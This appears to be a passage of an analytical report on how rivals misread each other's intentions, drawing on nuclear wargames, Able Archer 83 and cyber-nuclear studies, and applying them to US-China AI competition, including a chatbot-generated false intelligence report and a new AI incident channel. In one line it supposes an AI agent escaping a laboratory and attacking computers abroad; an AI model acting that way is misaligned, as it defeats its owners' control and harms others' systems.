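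Only the first reason, deterrence, is mainly a belief about what the rival would do, and players could be badly wrong about that without changing their choice. Suppose a country would gain 10 points from a limited nuclear strike but lose 1,000 if the enemy retaliated. The strike is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 percent. A president who thinks the chance is 90 percent when it is really 20 percent will hold back, as he would if he knew the true figure. The more ruthless he thinks the enemy is, the less likely he is to strike. Pauly's players could therefore have shown restraint whether they read their rivals accurately or badly overestimated the threat.

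The other reasons don't help much either. A general can think a nuclear weapon is the wrong tool for destroying a bridge without having any view about Moscow's intentions. Concern for reputation involves beliefs about what other people will think, but those people may be allies or voters at home rather than the rival.

Pauly also found that senior players were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. Games with students may therefore overstate how readily real leaders would escalate, but not necessarily how often they misread each other. Officials may be more cautious because they have a more vivid idea of what retaliation would mean, or more practice at finding reasons to wait, rather than because they read their rivals better.

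### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise that NATO held in November 1983, in which headquarters staff practised orders and communications while most troops stayed where they were. The Soviet Union took no part, but Soviet and other Warsaw Pact officers were watching. Some historians believe that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real nuclear attack. If so, their misreading of NATO's intentions was extremely dangerous.

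NATO's scenario began with a war in Yemen. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts how proxies of the two superpowers gradually drew their patrons into direct fighting, and how similar groups did the same in Syria and Iran. The Soviet Union then moved against Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. NATO staff were therefore practising their response to Soviet aggression, but an outside observer who picked up only the later stages would have seen them rehearsing the use of nuclear weapons.

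Jones (2008), in *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation*, treats the war scare as real and calls it a secret and dangerous confrontation. His later book draws on declassified documents. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* presents the book's case through the story of Leonard Perroots, an American lieutenant general who was warned that the Soviet Union had gone on high nuclear alert and chose not to respond. On this account, his inaction may have prevented an accidental nuclear war. A presidential advisory board that reviewed the intelligence in 1990 also took the Soviet fear seriously.

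Many accounts say that the alarm over Able Archer was set off by reports from Project RYaN, which the Soviet Union had set up to watch for signs that the West was planning a surprise attack. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly. The historian Mark Kramer had already called the episode a "non-crisis" in the title of a 2013 chapter. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, begins his review of Miles with other famous Cold War stories that probably aren't true, such as Khrushchev banging his shoe on a table at the United Nations.

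Each side's evidence has gaps. The reported Soviet alert suggests that some forces raised their readiness, but an alert is a precaution and doesn't show that Soviet generals expected an attack. Raising readiness for a few days could have been sensible even if they thought there was only a 1 percent chance that the exercise was a cover for war. The alert also doesn't show what the Politburo believed.

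Miles's point about RYaN removes one explanation for a scare, but leaders can become frightened without a working warning system. The observers' calm is better evidence against a scare because it shows how people watching at the time interpreted the exercise. But a calm report from an intelligence officer doesn't prove that the leader who read it in Moscow was calm. Miles asks separately whether Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack and whether Able Archer led them to consider striking first. A reported alert in Eastern Europe is weak support for the second claim, which is far more dramatic.

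If the scare was real, Western leaders probably made an error as well. They knew they weren't planning an attack and may have assumed that Moscow knew it too, which is the mistake Jervis found in the Senate hearing on NATO. Perroots may have held back because he correctly read the Soviet alert as defensive, or just because he thought doing nothing was safer than responding.

A study of Cold War nuclear exercises by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, suggests that the problem went well beyond one week in 1983. Each side watched the other's exercises and misunderstood the other's capabilities and intentions. The United States held only nine nuclear exercises between 1961 and 1970, partly because of the Vietnam War. In the same period, every Warsaw Pact exercise that American intelligence observed crossed the nuclear threshold.

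Military exercises are better evidence of what an army can do than of what it plans, because armies practise for wars they hope to avoid. An analyst could still easily conclude from the Soviet exercises that the Soviets intended to fight a nuclear war. IDA found that planners often wanted exercises to send a deterrent message to the other side as well as to train their own troops. Foreign observers weren't told that the exercises contained a message, and had to work out which parts were meant for them.

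### Bluffing for points in SIGNAL

Most of the older games ran only once or a few times, with different players and scenarios, so it's hard to tell what caused their outcomes. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analysed 425 plays of the same online game, SIGNAL, with 1,275 players. Some players joined through an experimental laboratory at Berkeley and others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

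Three people play the invented countries Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. They compete for up to five rounds to build the most towns and bases, gather the most resources and lose the least territory. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, they had only large ones. In the other 216, they also had "tailored" weapons, either small and precise or designed to disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether having tailored weapons makes nuclear use more likely.

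In each round, players first place signalling tokens on the map and choose cards for possible actions, which stay face down. The back of a card shows whether it is for building, conventional fighting or nuclear attack, but not where the player will use it. Players then decide which cards to carry out. They can bluff by putting tokens where they don't plan to act. Reddie and Goldblum also saw players ask for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and make and break alliances.

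Adding the smaller weapons made almost no difference to how often somebody used a nuclear weapon. The statistical model implies that this happened in 152 of the 209 games with large weapons only and in 158 of the 216 games with both kinds, about 73 percent each time. With this many games, a real difference of up to about nine percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

Players knew when the game would end, so some may have launched in the last round because nobody could retaliate afterwards. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded the last round, the figures fell to about 61 percent with large weapons only and 66 percent with both kinds, and the difference was still not statistically significant. That means the first strike came in the last round in roughly 41 of the 310 games with nuclear use, so most nuclear use had some other cause.

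A survey gave quite different results. The researchers described similar crises to 208 people, who could recommend as many responses as they liked. About 33 percent of those with only large nuclear weapons recommended nuclear use, compared with 64 percent of those who also had small ones. But the second group had three nuclear options and the first had only one, which made it easier for the second group to pick at least one. When the researchers counted only each person's top choice, the figures were about 9 and 15 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

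SIGNAL could be useful for studying misreading because players have live rivals and the software records every signal and action. Players placed an average of 22 signaling tokens on the map per round, so the data contain tens of thousands of signals. A researcher could compare each player's tokens with the attacks that followed to work out how often the player bluffed.

The bluffs in SIGNAL also differ from most of the deception in Intelligence Rising, where teams usually hid hostile plans and a rival who believed them committed a miss. A SIGNAL player can put a token on Purple's border without planning to attack, hoping that Purple will waste troops there. If Purple believes the signal, its mistake is a false alarm, even though the bluffer caused it on purpose.

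Reddie and Goldblum don't analyse how players interpreted each other's signals or measure what players expected. Defensive moves don't reliably show those expectations, since Purple might defend a border against an attack that it thinks is unlikely but would be disastrous. Before each action phase, the software could ask every player to estimate the likelihood of a nuclear strike by each nuclear rival. Games like these 425 would then produce thousands of predictions, along with a record of whether each predicted strike happened.

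### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied a danger that could make a rival's intentions very hard to read. If one country can hack another's nuclear command system, both may be tempted to act early. The vulnerable side may fear losing the ability to retaliate, and the hacking side may think it can attack safely.

They ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries, as well as online. Most players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State" in a dispute with the equally powerful "Other State" over a border region. The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups:

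- The first could hack Other State's nuclear command system, and Other State could hack theirs.
- The second could hack Other State's system and had no weakness of their own.
- The third had a weakness but couldn't hack Other State.
- The fourth had neither.

The teams wrote a plan for each of two scenarios, then answered surveys individually. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up a revolt, took over the region and threatened to use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State, and players learned from the briefing that Other State was considering a preemptive nuclear attack.

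No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. All of the teams that used them could hack their rival. Among teams that could hack without being vulnerable, 21 percent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that could both hack and be hacked. If the four groups were about equal in size, only around nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast with the other two groups, where no team used them, is more reliable.

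The teams with a weakness but no ability to hack didn't rush to strike first. Sixty percent of their players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said the weakness made them more restrained. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues conclude that fear was less dangerous than confidence in a new weapon. Of the 43 teams whose second plans explicitly discussed destroying or disabling Other State's nuclear forces, 39 planned to do so by hacking, and 19 of those also planned other attacks, such as air strikes.

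They describe this confidence as possible overconfidence, since teams relied heavily on their own hacking but often played down their rival's. The briefings may explain part of the difference. Players with the hacking tool read that it had a high probability of success, while players with the weakness read that this was the belief of Other State, which could have been mistaken. Better evidence for overconfidence comes from the second scenario, where about 30 percent of the teams without a hacking tool included one in their plans anyway.

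Players in this game mainly misjudged capability rather than intentions. Other State was scripted, and the briefing had described its hostile plans, so players who feared a nuclear attack weren't misreading its intentions. No opponent responded to the teams' actions. The surveys asked players to explain their own choices, such as why they had or hadn't used the hacking tool, but not to predict how a live rival would act.

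In their plans, many players chose hacking because they considered it less escalatory than other attacks, partly because it was covert. They were guessing how Other State's leaders would react when their nuclear command system stopped working. But one of the teams that faced this danger planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if anyone successfully attacked its command system. Others wanted to automate their nuclear forces or talked of a "dead hand," which would retaliate even if the leaders couldn't give the order.

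If a team that thought hacking was mild had faced that cabinet, it could have started a nuclear war while trying to avoid one. This example comes from only a few teams, and other vulnerable teams became more cautious, but a proper test would be easy to run. Half the teams would choose whether to hack and predict the response, while the other half would read that their command system had just failed and decide what to do. The difference between the predictions and the decisions would measure how badly attackers misjudge how a cyberattack looks to the other side.

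A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the danger also depends on how each country builds its networks. Highly centralised command systems are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate escalation. Complex systems, and those that entangle nuclear with conventional forces, make accidental escalation more likely. For example, a country might hack a network to disrupt its rival's tanks without knowing that it also carries nuclear orders. The rival could mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike.

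### What the rate of nuclear use can't reveal

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of SIGNAL games, while teams acting as cabinets chose nuclear use in 9 percent of their plans for Schneider and colleagues' second scenario. Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95 percent of Payne's games between language models. The first two rates can't be used to compare how often players misread their rivals, because the games were set up differently. SIGNAL's players were strangers on the internet competing for the highest score. The cabinets had no score to win, and anyone who wanted to launch had to persuade the rest of the team. One head of state reported being overruled and impeached for trying to launch.

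The reasons for restraint are also uncertain. Schneider and colleagues see evidence of a strong nuclear taboo in the players' reluctance to strike first. Ludvik thinks Pauly's records count against such a taboo, because senior players so rarely gave ethical reasons. Players in both sets of games mostly avoided nuclear weapons, and one who writes that nuclear war must be avoided at all costs could be expressing either horror or prudence. If researchers can't be sure why players held back even from the players' own explanations, they have even less chance of inferring from a launch what players believed about their rivals.

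The most promising evidence may already be in the archives. According to Ludvik, Pauly was working to put his game records online for other scholars. The players were people who advised presidents, and when officials declassify records of the games, they tend to withhold details of real weapons but release the players' arguments. Where both teams' discussions survive, researchers could compare each team's predictions about the other with what the other was planning at the time.

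## How far the nuclear findings apply to AI competition

The officials who played the Pentagon's nuclear games knew what a warhead could do to a city and assumed that a president would decide whether to use one. By the mid-1960s they also knew roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had. These conditions helped produce the games' results. Where AI competition lacks one of them, any finding that depends on it is doubtful.

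| Condition | Nuclear-era finding that depends on it | AI competition | Does the finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can count a rival's weapons | Better surveillance corrects exaggerated fears | Data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not | Weakened |
| Governments decide | Senior officials are reluctant to escalate | Companies make most choices about research and release | Weakened for attacks, fails for research |
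| The first mover gains a lasting advantage | States that expect to fall behind consider preventive attack | Experts disagree about the advantage | Yes, if leaders believe in it |
| Everyone understands the danger | Fear of retaliation holds leaders back | Governments and experts disagree about what the danger is | Fails, except where nuclear weapons are involved |
| Leaders can afford to wait | Protected weapons give them time to find out more | Years in the race itself, hours in a military incident | Yes, for incidents |
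| Rivals can talk and check | Hotlines and inspections reduce false alarms | A channel agreed in 2026, with no verification | Weakened |

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to North America. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts forecast that he would have hundreds within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 claiming that the United States was falling behind. Reconnaissance satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and the 1961 count put the United States ahead by about ten to one.

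This error about capability rested partly on a guess about intentions. Analysts could estimate how many missiles Soviet factories were able to build, but to forecast the size of the force, they also had to guess how many Khrushchev would order. The highest forecasts assumed that he would build as fast as he could. Instead, he ordered very few of the first model, which was slow to fuel and launch, and waited for better ones. He also wanted Americans to believe his boasts, so he helped cause their false alarm, just as bluffing players caused false alarms in SIGNAL.

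Satellites could correct the error because the early missiles needed large launch sites, but AI is harder to photograph. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem in essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In her essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that nuclear forces consisted of hardware that rivals could see and count, whereas AI progress lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

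Suppose a satellite shows a Chinese data centre with room for 100,000 advanced chips. American officials will credit Beijing's AGI project with 20,000 chips if they think Beijing means to devote 20 percent of them to it, and with 90,000 if they think the share is 90 percent. The two estimates rest on the same photograph and differ only because of what the officials believe about Beijing's intentions.

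Kreps thinks governments could learn more by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, without seeing each other's code. She thinks the long period of ambiguity before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, so she argues that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow and secretive one. Miles Brundage, in the next essay, sees speed as the danger. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that computers would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have hardly any time to set up the monitoring her argument relies on.

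Kreps describes 1945 to 1962 as a time of deep uncertainty, with repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Findings from that period, before the superpowers could count each other's weapons reliably, probably apply to AI better than findings from the later years of satellites and treaties. But even after the two sides had been counting each other's missiles for about two decades, a Soviet officer could not tell from the totals whether Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise or preparation for an attack.

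### Companies, governments and the advantage of coming first

Players in the nuclear games led countries or sat in cabinets. Kreps notes that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced AI work, on timetables that can differ from their governments', and that a company's misstep could cause an escalation no government had planned. The behaviour of Pauly's senior players may still be a fair guide to how a president would react to a proposal to bomb a Chinese data centre, but it is a poor guide to how the head of an AI company would decide whether to start a training run. That decision doesn't feel like an act of war, and the company also has competitors at home to worry about.

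Intelligence Rising at least puts players in the relevant roles, so some of its results can be compared with how real companies behave. No team delayed the final deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Brundage recalls that around 2023 real companies sometimes held models back for many months before release. By 2025 their published safety reports typically described external testing lasting days or weeks. He attributes some of the change to more mature safety procedures and some to competition. Real developers therefore seem to have been more patient than the players, at least while they had fewer rivals close behind.

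Players in Intelligence Rising often stole each other's models. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Kratsios is an interested party. If his accusation is accurate, American distrust on this point is justified, but a state might steal a rival's models either because it wants to dominate or because it fears being dominated.

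The nuclear record gives little support to the idea that whoever comes first stays ahead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it couldn't use them to gain lasting control over Soviet behaviour. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection edited by RAND and Perry World House, argues that AGI wouldn't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to the editors' summary of his essay, a state with AGI still couldn't count on destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a single strike, because the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off the internet, and the attacker could never rehearse the actual attack.

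If Fearon is right, losing an AI race would be much less disastrous than many strategists fear, and the ordinary findings about nuclear deterrence would still hold because the weapons would still be there. But Karl Mueller's essay in the same collection argues that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it in a first strike might attack, even if such a strike was not technically feasible. Peace would therefore hold only if people in Washington and Beijing accepted Fearon's argument. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins," which suggests that he might not accept it.

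The research on preventive war applies to AI competition better than most of the nuclear findings because it describes what leaders do when they expect to fall behind. Leaders can have that expectation whether or not the technology justifies it.

### Fear and time

Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's games. It worked because every player could picture what would follow a nuclear strike, but there is no equivalent shared picture of what AI could do. In September 2026, one employee of the AI company Anthropic publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Two months later, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump called the technology "almost completely good," though he said it had "some bad elements" and needed watching.

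The two governments may also worry about different dangers. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China sees AI as a risk to the security of its regime and ruling party as well as to international security. Suppose Beijing delays a powerful model because the model answers political questions too freely. American officials might take the delay as a sign that Beijing shares their fear of losing control of AI, and expect it to hold back in other areas too. Because Beijing's caution had a different motive, they could easily be wrong about its next move.

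A government that hears about a rival's new data centre can usually spend months finding out more, but one that detects incoming missiles can't. The older games, in which players had to decide within hours, are therefore of little use for understanding the slow part of an AI race. They are more relevant to military incidents involving AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. American officials give the same reason for adopting it. If both sides cut the time they spend on checks because they fear being slower, they will have less time to notice a mistake.

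### A technology with no finish line

Critics of the nuclear comparison often say that AI has no equivalent of the first bomb test. CNAS and Mazarr argue that advanced AI may arrive gradually instead. AI is also a commercial product. A company may buy chips to build a model it can sell as an office assistant, and its government may later use the same model to plan air strikes.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for RAND and Perry World House, say that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control. According to a summary by the collection's editors, nuclear technology has visible facilities and fairly few uses, so inspectors can check it without learning much else. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, and to tell them apart inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. The findings of nuclear arms control mostly do not hold under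 these conditions.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it separate hardware or a watermark that others could verify. They think companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. A watermark might reduce false alarms about civilian projects. But it would be less useful against a government that secretly trained military systems on civilian machines, and it wouldn't show what an openly military system was for.

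The lack of a finish line has some advantages for peace. In Abraham and colleagues' model, restraint is easier to sustain when each round is likely to pass without anyone reaching AGI, because the players expect to meet again. If AGI never arrives at a definite moment, there may be no last round in which cheating becomes safe. There would also be fewer sudden deadlines like those that led to betrayals late in Intelligence Rising. But two governments could misread each other's ordinary investment for years without a crisis that forced them to discuss their intentions.

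The case for using Cold War findings doesn't depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon. Mueller's three ways of averting an attack would apply to almost any valuable target: a government can protect it, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better than attacking. He recognises that covert sabotage weakens the threat of retaliation, since a state can't easily punish an attacker it can't identify. Jervis's security dilemma began with navies, so it doesn't depend on nuclear weapons either. The findings about how people judge rivals under uncertainty seem to apply well to AI, while those about counting, inspecting and retaliating depend much more on the weapon.

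### What Washington and Beijing believe about each other

Nobody has published a record of what American and Chinese leaders privately think the other side wants from AI. Their public statements are weaker evidence, because a government may exaggerate a rival's ambitions to justify its own spending, or play down its own ambitions to avoid alarming anyone.

American officials publicly treat China as a determined competitor. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

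Some critics argue that American companies helped create this picture because it was useful to them. The companies do have a motive. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material, citing competition with China in both requests. Two of the three people who first proposed MAIM also came from the industry: Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

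A motive doesn't make the claim false, however. China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan cites, gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, so Silicon Valley did not invent Chinese ambition. It is less clear that China is sprinting for AGI, and CNAS doubts that AGI guides Chinese AI the way it guides the leading American laboratories. The companies' critics have a stronger case when they say that officials have treated evidence of a strong Chinese AI industry as evidence of a Chinese plan to reach AGI first.

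Chip purchases show how hard it is to infer a government's plans from its behaviour. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. A government desperate to reach AGI quickly would presumably buy every good chip it could get. But a government might buy few because it was planning for a long race and didn't want to depend on a rival that could cut off supplies, or because it mainly wanted to protect its own manufacturers.

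Beijing has to interpret equally mixed American behaviour. On 16 November, two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, records that two Chinese ministries objected. At the summit, Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control.

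Jervis's hypothesis about centralisation predicts that Chinese officials would see the friendly summit and the new restrictions as parts of one American plan. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing realise that divisions within the Trump administration are behind the restrictions, which gives them a reason to stay close to the president. If that is true, they have avoided the error Jervis describes. They may even overestimate the divisions, since the Treasury and State departments, whose heads sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, had helped to draft the rules.

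Chinese views of American aims also vary. After an earlier summit in May, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But this is one academic institute's opinion, published after a friendly state visit, and it can't be taken as the government's private view.

### The Chinese ship and the chatbot

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

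Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, a kind of document that commanders were used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and cancelled the operation.

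Ten days later, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), a commentary in The Intercept, brought the incident to a wider audience and argued that it could have led to human extinction. The known facts support a narrower claim. CNN had four anonymous sources, one of whom gave the opinion that the report "almost started a war". *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP carried by The Straits Times, notes that CNN did not specify the ship's real cargo or destination. China might have answered a boarding with force, or it might have protested and demanded the ship back.

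The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously. The statement neither confirms nor denies the story. The later articles all rely on CNN for the incident itself, so they don't make it any more certain.

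The error began as a mistake about cargo and had nothing to do with a race to AGI. It would have become a mistake about intentions once officials concluded that China was helping someone build a nuclear weapon. If the cargo was harmless, a false alarm came very close to causing an armed encounter. The exercises imagine officials acting on a briefing about China before they know whether it is true, and this is a real case of that.

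The finding about time applies well here. Officials avoided a dangerous mistake because they took a second look, and nothing in the accounts suggests that waiting would have done much harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, one source said such errors were not isolated in American intelligence. Some longer-serving officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources said younger analysts in particular were likely to trust the tools too readily. These are impressions, and nobody has published a count of the errors.

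### The channel and the promise of human control

In May 2026, the Chinese government confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States (South China Morning Post, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet from September that announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents involving "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted a very similar channel, set up before a crisis. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel or what each side would tell the other.

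In the ship case, officials thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling until they discovered the chatbot's mistake, so they would have had no reason to use a channel for AI incidents. Once they discovered it, they called off the boarding and had nothing left to explain. An ordinary military line to Beijing would probably have been more useful. The new channel seems better suited to an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and attacks computers abroad, provided its owners know it has escaped.

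A channel is also much more useful if the two sides can send evidence through it. Suppose American officials think there is a 50 percent chance that China ordered a cyberattack, and they ask Beijing about it. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it nine times out of ten, a denial alone would lower the chance of guilt only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or 47 percent.

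Suppose Beijing also offers server records, and that an innocent government could produce convincing records 90 percent of the time, while a guilty one could fake them 20 percent of the time. If the records are convincing, the chance of guilt falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18 percent. In the earlier illustration based on Robot Insurgency, the president should cooperate with China only if the chance of guilt is below about 33 percent, so the records would change the decision, although the denial would not.

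Lonergan observes that the September agreement has no enforcement or verification mechanism. She prefers to judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate, rather than as arms control. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent similarly said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

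Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the official U.S. and Chinese accounts of the May summit and found that both governments promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Washington presented a set of practical deals, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Such ambiguity can help leaders reach an agreement, but it can also cause trouble later if one side does something it considers allowed and the other sees a broken promise.

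The agreement on military AI has the same weakness. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved." VOA found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The agreement goes further than one made in 2024 between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a rival would find compliance very hard to check.

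Even perfect compliance might not have prevented the incident with the ship because, as Biddle emphasises, a human was supervising the chatbot. An analyst asked the question and circulated the answer, and other people planned the boarding. A rule requiring someone to check the original evidence before an operation would have been more useful than one that only required a person to take part.

### Pledges between developers

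Developers have a similar problem with each other's promises. In 2025, according to Brundage, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This makes sense in an assurance game, but even a company that made its pledge sincerely could drop a safety test because it wrongly thinks a rival has dropped one, and still be following its policy.

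Such mistakes become more likely when more companies watch each other. Two companies make two judgements each time they assess one another, and three companies make six. At the 5 percent error rate used in the grim trigger example, three companies assessing each other every quarter would have about a 29 percent chance of going a year without a false accusation.

How well rivals can check a pledge depends on what it promises. If a developer pledges not to start a training run above a certain size before June, rivals could check this, at least roughly, against its chip purchases and electricity use. A promise to release a model only when it is safe gives them almost nothing to measure. On 22 November 2026 Wang published an essay on the loss of human control over superintelligence. According to VOA, he wrote that researchers would have to act in "meaningfully different" ways from the default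 path. A competitor in Beijing could believe him and still not know what Meta would do next.

Independent inspectors inside a company could see much more, but a Chinese developer would have to trust inspectors whom an American company had let in, and vice versa. Spying is an uncomfortable alternative. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading developers were years away from reliably defending themselves against skilled state attackers. A government that can break into a laboratory can check whether the laboratory is keeping its promises, but it can also steal the models, and the victim could not know that the intruder had come for reassurance.

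### Do confidence-building measures reduce misreading?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages could travel between them. They later agreed to notify each other of some missile launches and military exercises. These measures were inexpensive and could have prevented false alarms, but it's hard to prove that they did, because a crisis that never happened leaves few records. Rivals also tend to agree on such measures when relations are already improving, so any calm that followed may have had other causes.

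In January 1995 Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice got lost inside the Russian government and never reached the radar crews who saw the rocket rise. Russian officers briefly treated the rocket as a possible missile attack, even though Norway had done everything required of it. An AI channel run by the American Treasury could fail in the same way if an alert from Beijing didn't reach the military command that was about to respond.

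There is even less evidence on joint exercises. RAND's study with pairs of American and Chinese scholars produced proposals for stabilising the rivalry but did not test whether the scholars became better at predicting each other. Green's research suggests that playing a role against a live opponent helps people forecast decisions, but the disputes he studied were mostly about pay and business. No published study seems to have measured whether officials from rival states read each other's intentions more accurately after an exercise together.

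Such an exercise is still reasonable to try. Liao told VOA that people lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price." American and Chinese officials could start with the ship scenario. One team would find the false report and decide what to ask Beijing, and the other would decide how much to reveal about the cargo.

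More ambitiously, Kreps suggests that governments and companies build their own simulation systems, with shared rules for testing them, so that rivals could compare forecasts of how a crisis would unfold without giving up their secrets. She accepts that such systems could reinforce a mistaken assumption if governments treated the results as neutral truth. Two rivals who agreed on a wrong forecast might be calmer for a while, but both would be surprised when the crisis unfolded differently.

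An evaluation of a joint exercise should measure misses as well as false alarms, because a drop in false alarms may only mean that officials have become more trusting. Suppose a group of officials recognises 80 percent of a rival's hostile moves before the exercise and wrongly accuses the rival over 30 percent of its harmless ones. If those rates fall to 66 and 17 percent afterwards, the officials are no better at telling hostile moves from harmless ones, and their *d′*, which measures that ability, is still about 1.37.
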